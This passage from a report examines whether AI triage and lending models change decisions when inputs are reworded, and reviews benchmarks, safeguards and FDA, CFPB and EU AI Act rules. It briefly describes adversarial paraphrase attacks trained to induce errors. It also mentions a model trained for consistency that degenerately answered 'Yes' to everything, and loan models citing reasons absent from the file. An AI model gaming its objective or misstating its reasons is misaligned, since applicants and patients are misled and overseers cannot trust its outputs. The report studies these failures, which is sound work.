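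Simulated users were little better at predicting how real users would do. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the human results. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

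To see whether simulations at least identified the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If simulations predicted differences between scenarios perfectly, b would be 1. For choosing the right action, b was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. When simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than another, real people therefore scored only 6 to 10 points higher. For naming conditions, b was close to zero or slightly negative, so the simulations had no predictive value.

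The rewording experiments that relied on messages written by language models have the same problem. If simulated patients vary less than real ones, these experiments may miss the phrasings that cause the most trouble.

Simulations can still help developers find faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated users to test three health chatbots already in service, including one in South Africa that advises parents and preschool teachers about hearing problems. In one simulated conversation, a parent reports signs of meningitis in a child after an ear infection. If the chatbot responds badly, the developers have a fault to fix, though they can't learn from the simulation how often it will happen.

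### Evidence from patients and borrowers

Studies of AI triage in actual care mostly measure how often the advice was wrong. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. Part of the range comes from how studies defined these errors, since the study with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI.

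These rates can't be applied to current chatbots, because the reviewed tools include older symptom checkers and at least one study dates from the COVID-19 surge, before language-model chatbots were in wide use. The absence of reported harm is also limited evidence of safety, because a small study is unlikely to include a rare disaster. For example, one team in the review individually checked 21 critical assessments and found that none had compromised a patient's safety.

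The review also reports the share of patients who act on the advice, which rewording experiments can't measure. In one study, 60% of users who got over-cautious advice intended to follow it. In another, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of those patients may have had good reason to ignore the advice or may have gone elsewhere for care.

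None of these error rates measures robustness to wording. To measure it, researchers would have to reword real patients' messages without changing the facts and run them through the same system again. They could do this afterwards, without affecting anyone's care.

There is even less evidence from working lenders. The mortgage audits and Priest's complaint study used real records, but the researchers ran their tests outside the companies that had handled those records. Chen and colleagues studied a system in use at a lender but did not test whether rewording an application would change its recommendations. These studies cannot show how often an applicant's phrasing changes the decision on a real loan.

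## Whether stronger models and safeguards remove the instability

Most of the models that changed their answers in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. If the newer models' answers no longer depend on wording, the problem may shrink as hospitals and lenders upgrade. Tests from the past year show a large improvement, but only some are medical and none involves lending.

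### Getting every version right

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google gave elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, to 18 models released since July 2026. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. The researchers ran every prompt six times. If a model got prompt *j* right in c_j of its six runs, then

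family score = Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. Each factor is the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right. It is 1 if the model was right six times, 1/3 if five times, 1/15 if four times and 0 otherwise. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs therefore costs two-thirds of the family's score.

| Model | One attempt right | Same prompt right four times | All four prompts right four times |
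|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum reasoning effort, was correct on 93.4% of single attempts, but it got all sixteen attempts right in only 73.7% of families, the groups of four versions of the same prompt. If the attempts were independent, that second figure would be about 34%. It was higher because Fable usually got a given prompt either right every time or wrong every time, so requiring every repeat of a prompt to be correct lowered its score by only two points. Most of the drop came from requiring all four versions to be correct. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing prompt.

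Fable's 73.7% can't be read as rewording flipping a quarter of its answers, because a variant can have a different right answer from the original, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least one older model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading an image, and on text-only families the top nine models scored 83% to 97%. People solved 90.8% of the original prompts. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all four prompts in a family right 68% of the time.

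The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is large, and larger than earlier research would have suggested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier models' reliability on multi-step tasks had improved much less than their accuracy.

Worst-case error counts a question as wrong if the model answers any of its wordings incorrectly, and all-correct accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly under every wording. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), Yu, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that lead other models to wrong answers. They started with 5,437 general-knowledge questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, about 55% of the set. A single paraphrase led GPT-5 to a wrong answer 9.8% of the time. When each question had five paraphrases, at least one produced a wrong answer for 25.3% of the questions.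 If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been 40%, so some questions must be prone to failure under many wordings. If we also count the questions that GPT-5 missed at the start, its all-correct accuracy was about 41%.

These questions were not medical or financial. The paraphrasing model was rewarded in training for causing errors, so its paraphrases were closer to an attack than to natural variation. The rates also include variation that occurs when the same question is rerun unchanged. On two other question sets, GPT-5's worst-case rates were 13.3% and 11.9%.

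A model can answer a medical question much worse on some runs than on others, even when the input is identical. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), models answered 60 clinical cases ten times each. When only the worst of the ten answers counted, the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds.

### Newer models on medical text

The most relevant test of current models is *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026). Xia took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and rewrote each in six styles, including very polite, anxious, dialectal and poorly educated, while keeping a checklist of facts fixed. Eight models gave the most likely diagnosis three times per version, in Chinese and English. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was 97.9% in its worst style and 99.1% in its best. Claude Fable 5.2 scored between 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4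 Carbon between 96.7% and 97.8%.

Xia also compared Gemini 4 Carbon's main diagnoses case by case. Their wording differed between the neutral and poorly educated versions in 22 cases (5.5%), and only in detail. Gemini gave the same diagnosis in all three runs of an identical text 92% of the time, which implies that two identical runs differ in about 5% of cases. The writing style therefore added little or no variation beyond what rerunning the same text produces.

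This is good evidence that the strongest models can ignore style when they diagnose common illnesses from complete descriptions. Harder cases may differ, because a model that is right 98% of the time is rarely close to choosing another answer. The test is also weak evidence about triage. Xia compared the rest of each answer, including the recommended next steps, by counting shared words or pairs of characters. This method can miss reversed advice, since only a few added words turn "go to hospital today" into "no need to go to hospital today". Xia also expects conversations to be more sensitive to style, because a patient's way of speaking can change what the model asks next.

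*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested how Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between conflicting medical values. On average, decisions flipped less than 9% of the time at every level of paraphrasing, compared with 3% when the text was identical. The difference was not statistically significant, though that doesn't prove paraphrasing had no effect. A positive control that reversed the values at stake changed far more decisions.

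In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) found average consistency scores of 0.93 to 0.97 for the models' answers to questions from the public about avian flu. They asked 15 questions 30 times each, then added instructions such as "think step by step" in five variants and ran each variant 30 times. To score consistency, a program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction.

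Those scores are less impressive than they look, because two answers with nothing in common would get about 0.5 on the scale of 0 to 1. For the rewordings, the researchers compared averages of 30 answers, which smooths out differences between individual answers. This may be why GPT-5 seemed more consistent across different wordings than across repeats of the same one. Although the questions are about health, the scores measure how similar the answers are, not whether they lead to the same decision. Similarity scores can also miss a negation, as Alkaeed and colleagues warned.

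Progress in medicine may also be slower than elsewhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models succeeded more consistently over repeated attempts on every benchmark except HealthBench, which tests health advice. The newest models in the loan-application experiments were released in 2025.

### How much of the instability comes from the scoring

Some apparent flips are caused by the way answers are scored. Many tests of wording compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, or search its reply for an exact phrase. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions on each of six general benchmarks. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation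 was only 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the replies matched the right answer.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Janeiro, Videau and colleagues trained models on the same material in different wordings. Standard multiple-choice scoring still showed a gap of more than two points between the models. Scoring each option by its most favourable paraphrase cut the gap to less than one point. This method is a fair way to find out what a model knows, but a patient sends only one wording, which may not be the favourable one.

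In Xia's study, a keyword count suggested that models lost 6.85 percentage points of the key facts when patients wrote in a less educated style. Most of the apparent loss occurred because the models repeated the patient's phrase, "a heavy pressure in the chest", while the checklist used "retrosternal crushing pain".

The objection applies to some of the evidence on flips more than the rest. Alkaeed and colleagues used the probabilities of answer letters, so their flip rates may be too high. The mortgage audits required a plain "approve" or "deny", which leaves less room for error. If a lender's software reads replies with a rigid script, a misread reply is a real failure for the applicant.

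Better scoring also leaves much of the instability in individual answers. When people marked the answers for Hua and colleagues, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions of the instructions. Average accuracy barely changed, but for about a quarter of questions, changing the instructions could change whether the answer was right. When models do the marking, the result can also depend on which model is used. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a clinical safety instruction appeared to make Gemini 3.5 Flash worse according to one model judge and better according to another.

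### Copying facts into fixed fields

If stronger models still sometimes change their decisions after small input changes, one option is for a hospital or lender to use the model only to copy facts into a form, such as "income", "monthly debts" or "onset of pain", and have a fixed rule make the decision. Tone and spelling then matter only if they change what the model copies. This goes further than rewriting every message in a standard style, because no model reads free text at the decision stage. The system can also ask a question when a field is empty. A field for onset would have prompted the chatbot in the Oxford experiment to ask how quickly the headache began.

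The weak point is the step where the model copies out the facts. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, asked seven models to extract clinical facts from plain and emotional accounts. All seven found 92.5% to 95% of the facts in the plain accounts. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's extraction score by 39% but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. Concise answers also score higher, so GPT-5 may have become wordier without losing many facts. Even so, a hospital can't assume that tone doesn't affect extraction.

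Lenders can check a copied income figure against a payslip, but no document confirms when a patient's pain began. A form also leaves out anything its designers didn't foresee, such as an illness that explains a borrower's missed payments.

### Voting over several wordings

Another safeguard is to put the same case to the model in several wordings and take the majority answer. Suppose each of five versions has a 10% chance of producing an error, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three versions are:

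10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086

A majority vote across the five versions would cut the error rate from 10% to 0.86% if their errors were independent. But all five describe the same patient to the same model, and if the model has not learned that a symptom is dangerous, rewording won't help. Suppose it gets 8% of cases wrong in every version, and on the other 92% each version errs independently about 2.2% of the time. Each version is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority vote is wrong in 8.01% of cases rather than 0.86%.

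*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ρ is the average correlation between errors. In the example with shared errors, ρ is about 0.78, so five versions count as about 1.2 independent votes. Adding versions doesn't help much, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from April 2025, on factual and mathematical questions. Voting over paraphrases changed GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 75.1% on one factual question set and from 94.0% to 93.6% on one mathematical set. Across all models and question sets, accuracy never rose or fell by more than five percentage points.

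In the same study, having models write their own paraphrases before answering raised the share of right answers for six of seven models, but often because the models declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12% while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, a small gain that does not justify the added errors in medicine.

Mistakes might be more independent across different models. A panel of different models should help with the flips that Zhang and colleagues found, because those differed from model to model, but it helps less with mistakes that have other causes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated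 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, and on that benchmark the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

### Training a model to be consistent

Anti-bias prompts worked for some models and backfired for others, but a developer can also change the model itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on pairs of differently worded yes-or-no questions about the same chest X-ray. Training minimised

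L = ½[D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p)] + λ[−log p(y) − log p′(y)]

where p and p′ are the model's answer probabilities under the two wordings, and y is the right answer. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the first part penalises inconsistency. The second part penalises wrong answers, and λ sets its weight.

The second part is essential because a model trained for consistency alone learned to answer "Yes" to everything, so its answers never changed but were useless. With both parts, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions, and from 13.6% to 7.8% on a second set of X-rays.

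On the first set, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. If those accuracy figures hold for both wordings, the earlier formula, average error = f/2 + s, implies that the share of questions the model got wrong both times (s) rose from about 8.5% to 15.5%. Much of the training's effect was to turn unstable answers into stable mistakes. On the second set, accuracy rose by three points, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

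Ordinary medical training can make a model less stable. Shen and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reversed 27% of its correct judgements when a patient's account contradicted the clinical evidence, while a version with extra medical training reversed half.

### Sending disagreements to a person

A system can also run each case in several wordings, act only if the answers are unanimous, and refer the other cases to a doctor or underwriter. If the model erred 10% of the time on each of five wordings, and those errors were independent, the system would refer 41% of cases and accept a unanimous wrong answer in only one case in 100,000. If the errors were shared as in the second voting example, it would refer about 10% of cases, but the error rate among the rest would fall only from 10% to 8.8%, because the system doesn't refer cases that the model gets wrong in every wording.

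The workload could be heavy, since in tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers to paraphrased versions of 8% to 30% of questions, depending on the question set. Using the model's confidence instead would avoid the extra runs, but Alkaeed and colleagues found that changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in the answer.

Referral also helps only if the reviewer catches the mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. Suppose a model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and a doctor who checked every case from scratch would catch 64 of them. If the doctor accepts half the recommendations without really checking, the doctor will catch only about 32. A better model may make this bias worse, since a reviewer who has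 agreed with the last 200 recommendations has little reason to study the next one. Plausible explanations also make it worse, as with the loan refusal that was attributed to a low credit score when the applicant's grammar may have made the difference.

A hospital can reduce the bias by having the doctor record a judgement before seeing the model's answer. When the model's answers differ, the software can show both, so the doctor has no single recommendation to defer to.

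Doctors also influence models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from about 74% to 95% after it received context from an expert, but clinicians' input could steer models towards harmful advice too. If a doctor tells the model what they suspect, its agreement is not an independent second opinion.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

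Testing can cover only the wordings someone thought to try. Certified robustness methods aim to guarantee mathematically that no change within a defined range can alter the decision. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, came from image recognition. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer.

For text, the random alteration can be hiding most of the words. Take a message of 100 words and let each copy show the model ten of them, chosen at random. If somebody replaces *m* words, a copy that shows none of the replaced words is unaffected. The share of copies that can change their answer is therefore at most

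Δ = 1 − C(100 − m, 10) / C(100, 10)

For two replaced words, Δ is 19.1%. If more than 69.1% of all possible copies produce the answer "see a doctor", at least half will still do so after any two replacements, so the decision can't flip. In practice, the operator estimates this share from a large sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The guarantee requires the model to judge a patient thousands of times, each time from only a tenth of the message. Even if every copy agreed, the guarantee would stop at six replaced words, because Δ passes 50% at the seventh. An ordinary paraphrase changes many more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a vote among models is stable if a majority of them give the same answer under every permitted change. This guarantee could cover paraphrases, but somebody would first have to establish that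 those models are stable.

Smoothing has a deeper problem in medicine, because it counts replaced words regardless of their meaning. Replacing "gradually" with "suddenly" in a description of a headache changes only one word, but it should change the advice. A system whose guarantee covers one-word changes to that message would have to give the same advice for both versions.

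## What medical and lending rules require

None of these safeguards completely removes the instability, so patients and borrowers depend partly on whether the law makes companies test for it. US law mostly doesn't require such testing. Several rules deal with the consequences of unstable answers, such as discrimination and badly explained refusals, but none of them requires a company to reword its inputs and count how many decisions change. The European Union has a general robustness requirement, but it won't apply to lending until December 2027.

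### Medical software that escapes device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The agency's current interpretation of the exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the four criteria come from the statute. A tool escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

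1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

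A language model that reads a patient's record and gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses can meet all four criteria. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate.

Whether the FDA regulates a tool depends partly on urgency. The FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that recommends either conservative care or a surgeon for chronic back pain, but it would regulate the same tool for acute back pain after an injury. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis for a recommendation. A tool that triages emergencies is therefore a medical device. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice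 to professionals.

The FDA's position on note-writing tools is less clear. The agency says it does not intend to regulate, for example, software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it is still unclear how the agency views the full range of documentation tools.

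For exempt tools, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they validated the software and name any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected input. The guidance does not include a test of whether rewording a note would change the software's recommendation.

The fourth criterion is also a weak safeguard against effects of wording. A doctor can check whether the symptoms and guidelines a tool cites are correct. But if the tool's explanation left out the influence of the patient's tone, as Gemma 3 12B's explanations usually left out the influence of the quality of loan applicants' English, the doctor would see a plausible justification for whichever answer the tool gave.

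### Chatbots and the first cleared products

Software that advises patients is a device, but commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. This is mainly because device status depends on what the maker intends the product to do, and OpenAI has said that its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that answers a patient at home may therefore not need the FDA review required for a tool that helps a doctor in an emergency.

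The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI. However, the consultancy Innolitics says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the agency cleared a product with a language model, from the company UpDoc, in December 2025. The spokesperson and Innolitics may define generative AI devices differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversation on the outside with a fixed protocol on the inside. That resembles the design in which a model collects the facts and a fixed rule makes the decision.

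### What the FDA may ask of generative AI devices

The FDA is still working on guidance for generative AI devices. Until it publishes that guidance, a developer has to show that its product is safe and effective under the general rules for devices. On 7 January 2026, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is the best indication of what rules may come. It suggests assessing these products somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests first and then evidence from realistic use. Innolitics lists ten areas the tests could cover. One, robustness, includes repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations. Another covers differences between patient groups,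 including those with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

Those two areas closely match individual instability and group disparity, and the repeated runs would measure rerun noise. The developer would have to test the finished product rather than the model inside it, which could reveal faults like the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. The FDA would also count unnecessary referrals as harm, so a product couldn't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

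How much evidence a developer needs would depend on how strongly the product directs a patient's actions and how bad a wrong answer could be. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would be rated high-risk even if the product added "talk to your doctor." But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't said how much testing each risk level would require or which products would count as devices.

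The pass mark is also undecided. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to compare a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. If it compared only average accuracy, a product could match the typical clinician even if rewording the input changed its advice to many patients. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the more basic criticism that the paper doesn't discuss how developers should set the requirements that a pass mark would be based on.

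The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices approved, supports this because a study before launch covers only one version of the model. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Ordinary monitoring would miss most flips, because each patient sends only one version of a message. To catch them, a company would have to run reworded copies of real messages through the model or repeat the original tests on a schedule. WSGR, another law firm, lists scheduled retesting among the paper's options.

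None of this is binding yet. The FDA states that the paper is not even draft guidance. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but did not issue its main guidance until years later.

### The health-care discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under it on "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI. As issued, the rule gave providers such as hospitals and clinics until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

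The 2024 rule did not prescribe a test. It clearly covers a tool that takes the patient's sex into account, so a hospital might reasonably swap the sex in some test cases and compare the answers. But a misspelling or an anxious tone does not measure a protected trait, and a hospital could meet the duty without testing either. The rule's future is uncertain because an April 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to stop basing rules and enforcement on unequal effects alone.

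### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and predates language models, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Its official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but left these notice requirements unchanged, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

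An unstable model makes it hard for a lender to meet its duty to give the real reason for a refusal, although the duty does not require evidence of robustness. Gemma 3 12B refused a dental hygienist, citing a low credit score, but approved a better-written version of the letter with the same score. If the grammar made the difference, a notice that cited the score would not give the real reason. The lender probably wouldn't know, because it would have seen only one version of the letter. Audits have also found models giving different reasons for refusing the same application, and reasons with no basis in the file.

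A scorecard makes the duty much easier to meet. The lender can compare the points an applicant received for each field with the points available, and report the fields where the applicant lost the most points. A language model's decision has no such breakdown, but a lender can test the model's explanation by changing the fact it cites and running the application again. If the explanation cites only a low credit score, and the model still refuses the applicant after the score is raised, the explanation was at best incomplete. The test can't identify reasons the explanation left out.

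### The end of disparate-impact liability under Regulation B

Until 2026, Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, such as race or national origin. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another practice could meet that need equally well with less unequal results.

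Suppose a lender's model marks applicants down for grammatical errors, and people who grew up speaking another language make more of them. Under the old test, those applicants could have challenged the practice without proving that the lender meant to exclude them. The lender would have had to show that grammar helped it judge risk. Even then, the applicants could have argued that the lender should correct the grammar in their letters before the model reads them.

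The CFPB removed the disparate impact test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in a rule that it published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB's main argument is that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and does not mention effects. The old test relied on the Act's legislative history. The CFPB also argues that the test may push lenders to balance their decisions by race, which could itself be unconstitutional.

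NCLC replies that the Supreme Court developed the test in a case about an employment law with similar wording, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote the credit law. Courts and regulators accepted disparate-impact claims for 50 years, and Congress amended the credit law several times in that period without ending them. But Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the credit law lacks the kind of wording that usually supports such claims, and that the current Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

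Two fair-lending organisations and two consultancies sued the CFPB on 27 May. They say the rule contradicts the Act and the CFPB broke rulemaking procedures. They also dispute the appointment of the bureau's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so lenders are subject to the new version. The two sides are scheduled to file arguments until 12 January 2027.

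### Laws that still cover unequal effects

The CFPB's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but NCLC points out that people could still bring them because the claims come from the Act itself.

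State laws matter most for car loans, credit cards and other borrowing unrelated to housing. According to Greenberg Traurig, courts or agencies in New York and Illinois have allowed disparate-impact claims over credit. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may still break state law. Applicants can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the federal credit law and ask a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

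### Which wording effects count as discrimination

Regulation B's new commentary still covers neutral criteria that stand in for a protected trait, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that trait. The table applies this standard to the kinds of effect seen in the experiments. Courts may classify these effects differently, especially where a model's output changes with race and nobody at the lender intended it to.

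| Effect | Regulation B since July 2026 | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
|---|---|---|
| A lender tells the model to prefer familiar-sounding names in order to exclude a group | Intentional discrimination | Intentional discrimination |
| The file states the applicant's race and the model approves fewer Black applicants | Probably disparate treatment, though the lender may deny any intent | Probably disparate treatment |
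| The model reacts to the neighbourhood's racial make-up without the lender intending it | Probably an unequal effect only, so not covered | Possible disparate impact |
| The model marks down errors that are common in second-language English | Unequal effect only, so not covered | Possible disparate impact |
| A random typo or the order of the fields changes the decision | Not discrimination | Not discrimination |

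A lender's liability can depend on its intent, even when the model behaves identically. In the Bank of England experiment, Gemma approved far fewer applicants with Black names when instructed to compare names and regions with those of successful past borrowers. A lender that wrote this instruction to keep Black applicants out would be discriminating intentionally. If it wrote the instruction carelessly, applicants would receive the same refusals but might have no claim under Regulation B.

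The change also gives lenders less reason to audit their models. Previously, finding and fixing an unequal effect reduced a lender's risk of losing a disparate-impact case under Regulation B. Now it reduces that risk only under the remaining laws that allow such cases. A lender might even worry that if it finds an unequal effect and keeps using the model, a plaintiff will cite that choice as evidence of intentional discrimination.

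Random instability falls outside discrimination law because it doesn't single out a protected group. If an applicant is denied a loan because of extra spaces, the strongest protection in Regulation B is the lender's duty to give accurate reasons for the denial.

### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors have expected banks to check their statistical models since at least 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance describes good practice as testing a model before use, comparing its predictions with what later happened, and monitoring it for changes. It applies the same principles to models a bank buys from another company.

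The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. A bank therefore has detailed federal advice on validating a scorecard but not a language model. For tools it does not cover, the guidance says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

Supervisors still have some oversight of language models. If a language model copies figures from payslips into a statistical credit model, the guidance still covers the credit model, and it lists the quality of a model's inputs among the sources of risk. A bank that followed the guidance would therefore have reason to check the copied figures. Supervisors can also act against unsafe practices or violations of law, whatever technology is involved.

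Even for ordinary models, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC said in the same bulletin that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, but such a request only collects opinions and imposes no duties.

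### Robustness under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. An applicant's misspelled letter fits that description. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must meet these requirements and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

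Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients are high-risk. AI in medical devices is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for much diagnostic software. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it a health question.

These duties do not apply yet because a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The start date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in medical devices moved to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Cooley explains that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Those standards may eventually specify how to test robustness, which Article 15 does not do.

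A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the system's design. If a lender's software runs on another company's language model, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. The replacement could alter many decisions even if the rest of the software stayed the same.

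### No numerical limit on flips

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on the flip rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the FDA's discussion paper lists paraphrases among the things to test but gives no pass mark. For now, a company that measures its flip rate has to decide what rate is acceptable.

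## The evidence that would justify deployment

Because the law sets no limit, a hospital or lender has to choose its own and show that the model stays within it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a model that reads what patients or loan applicants write, the argument needs at least nine claims.

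| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
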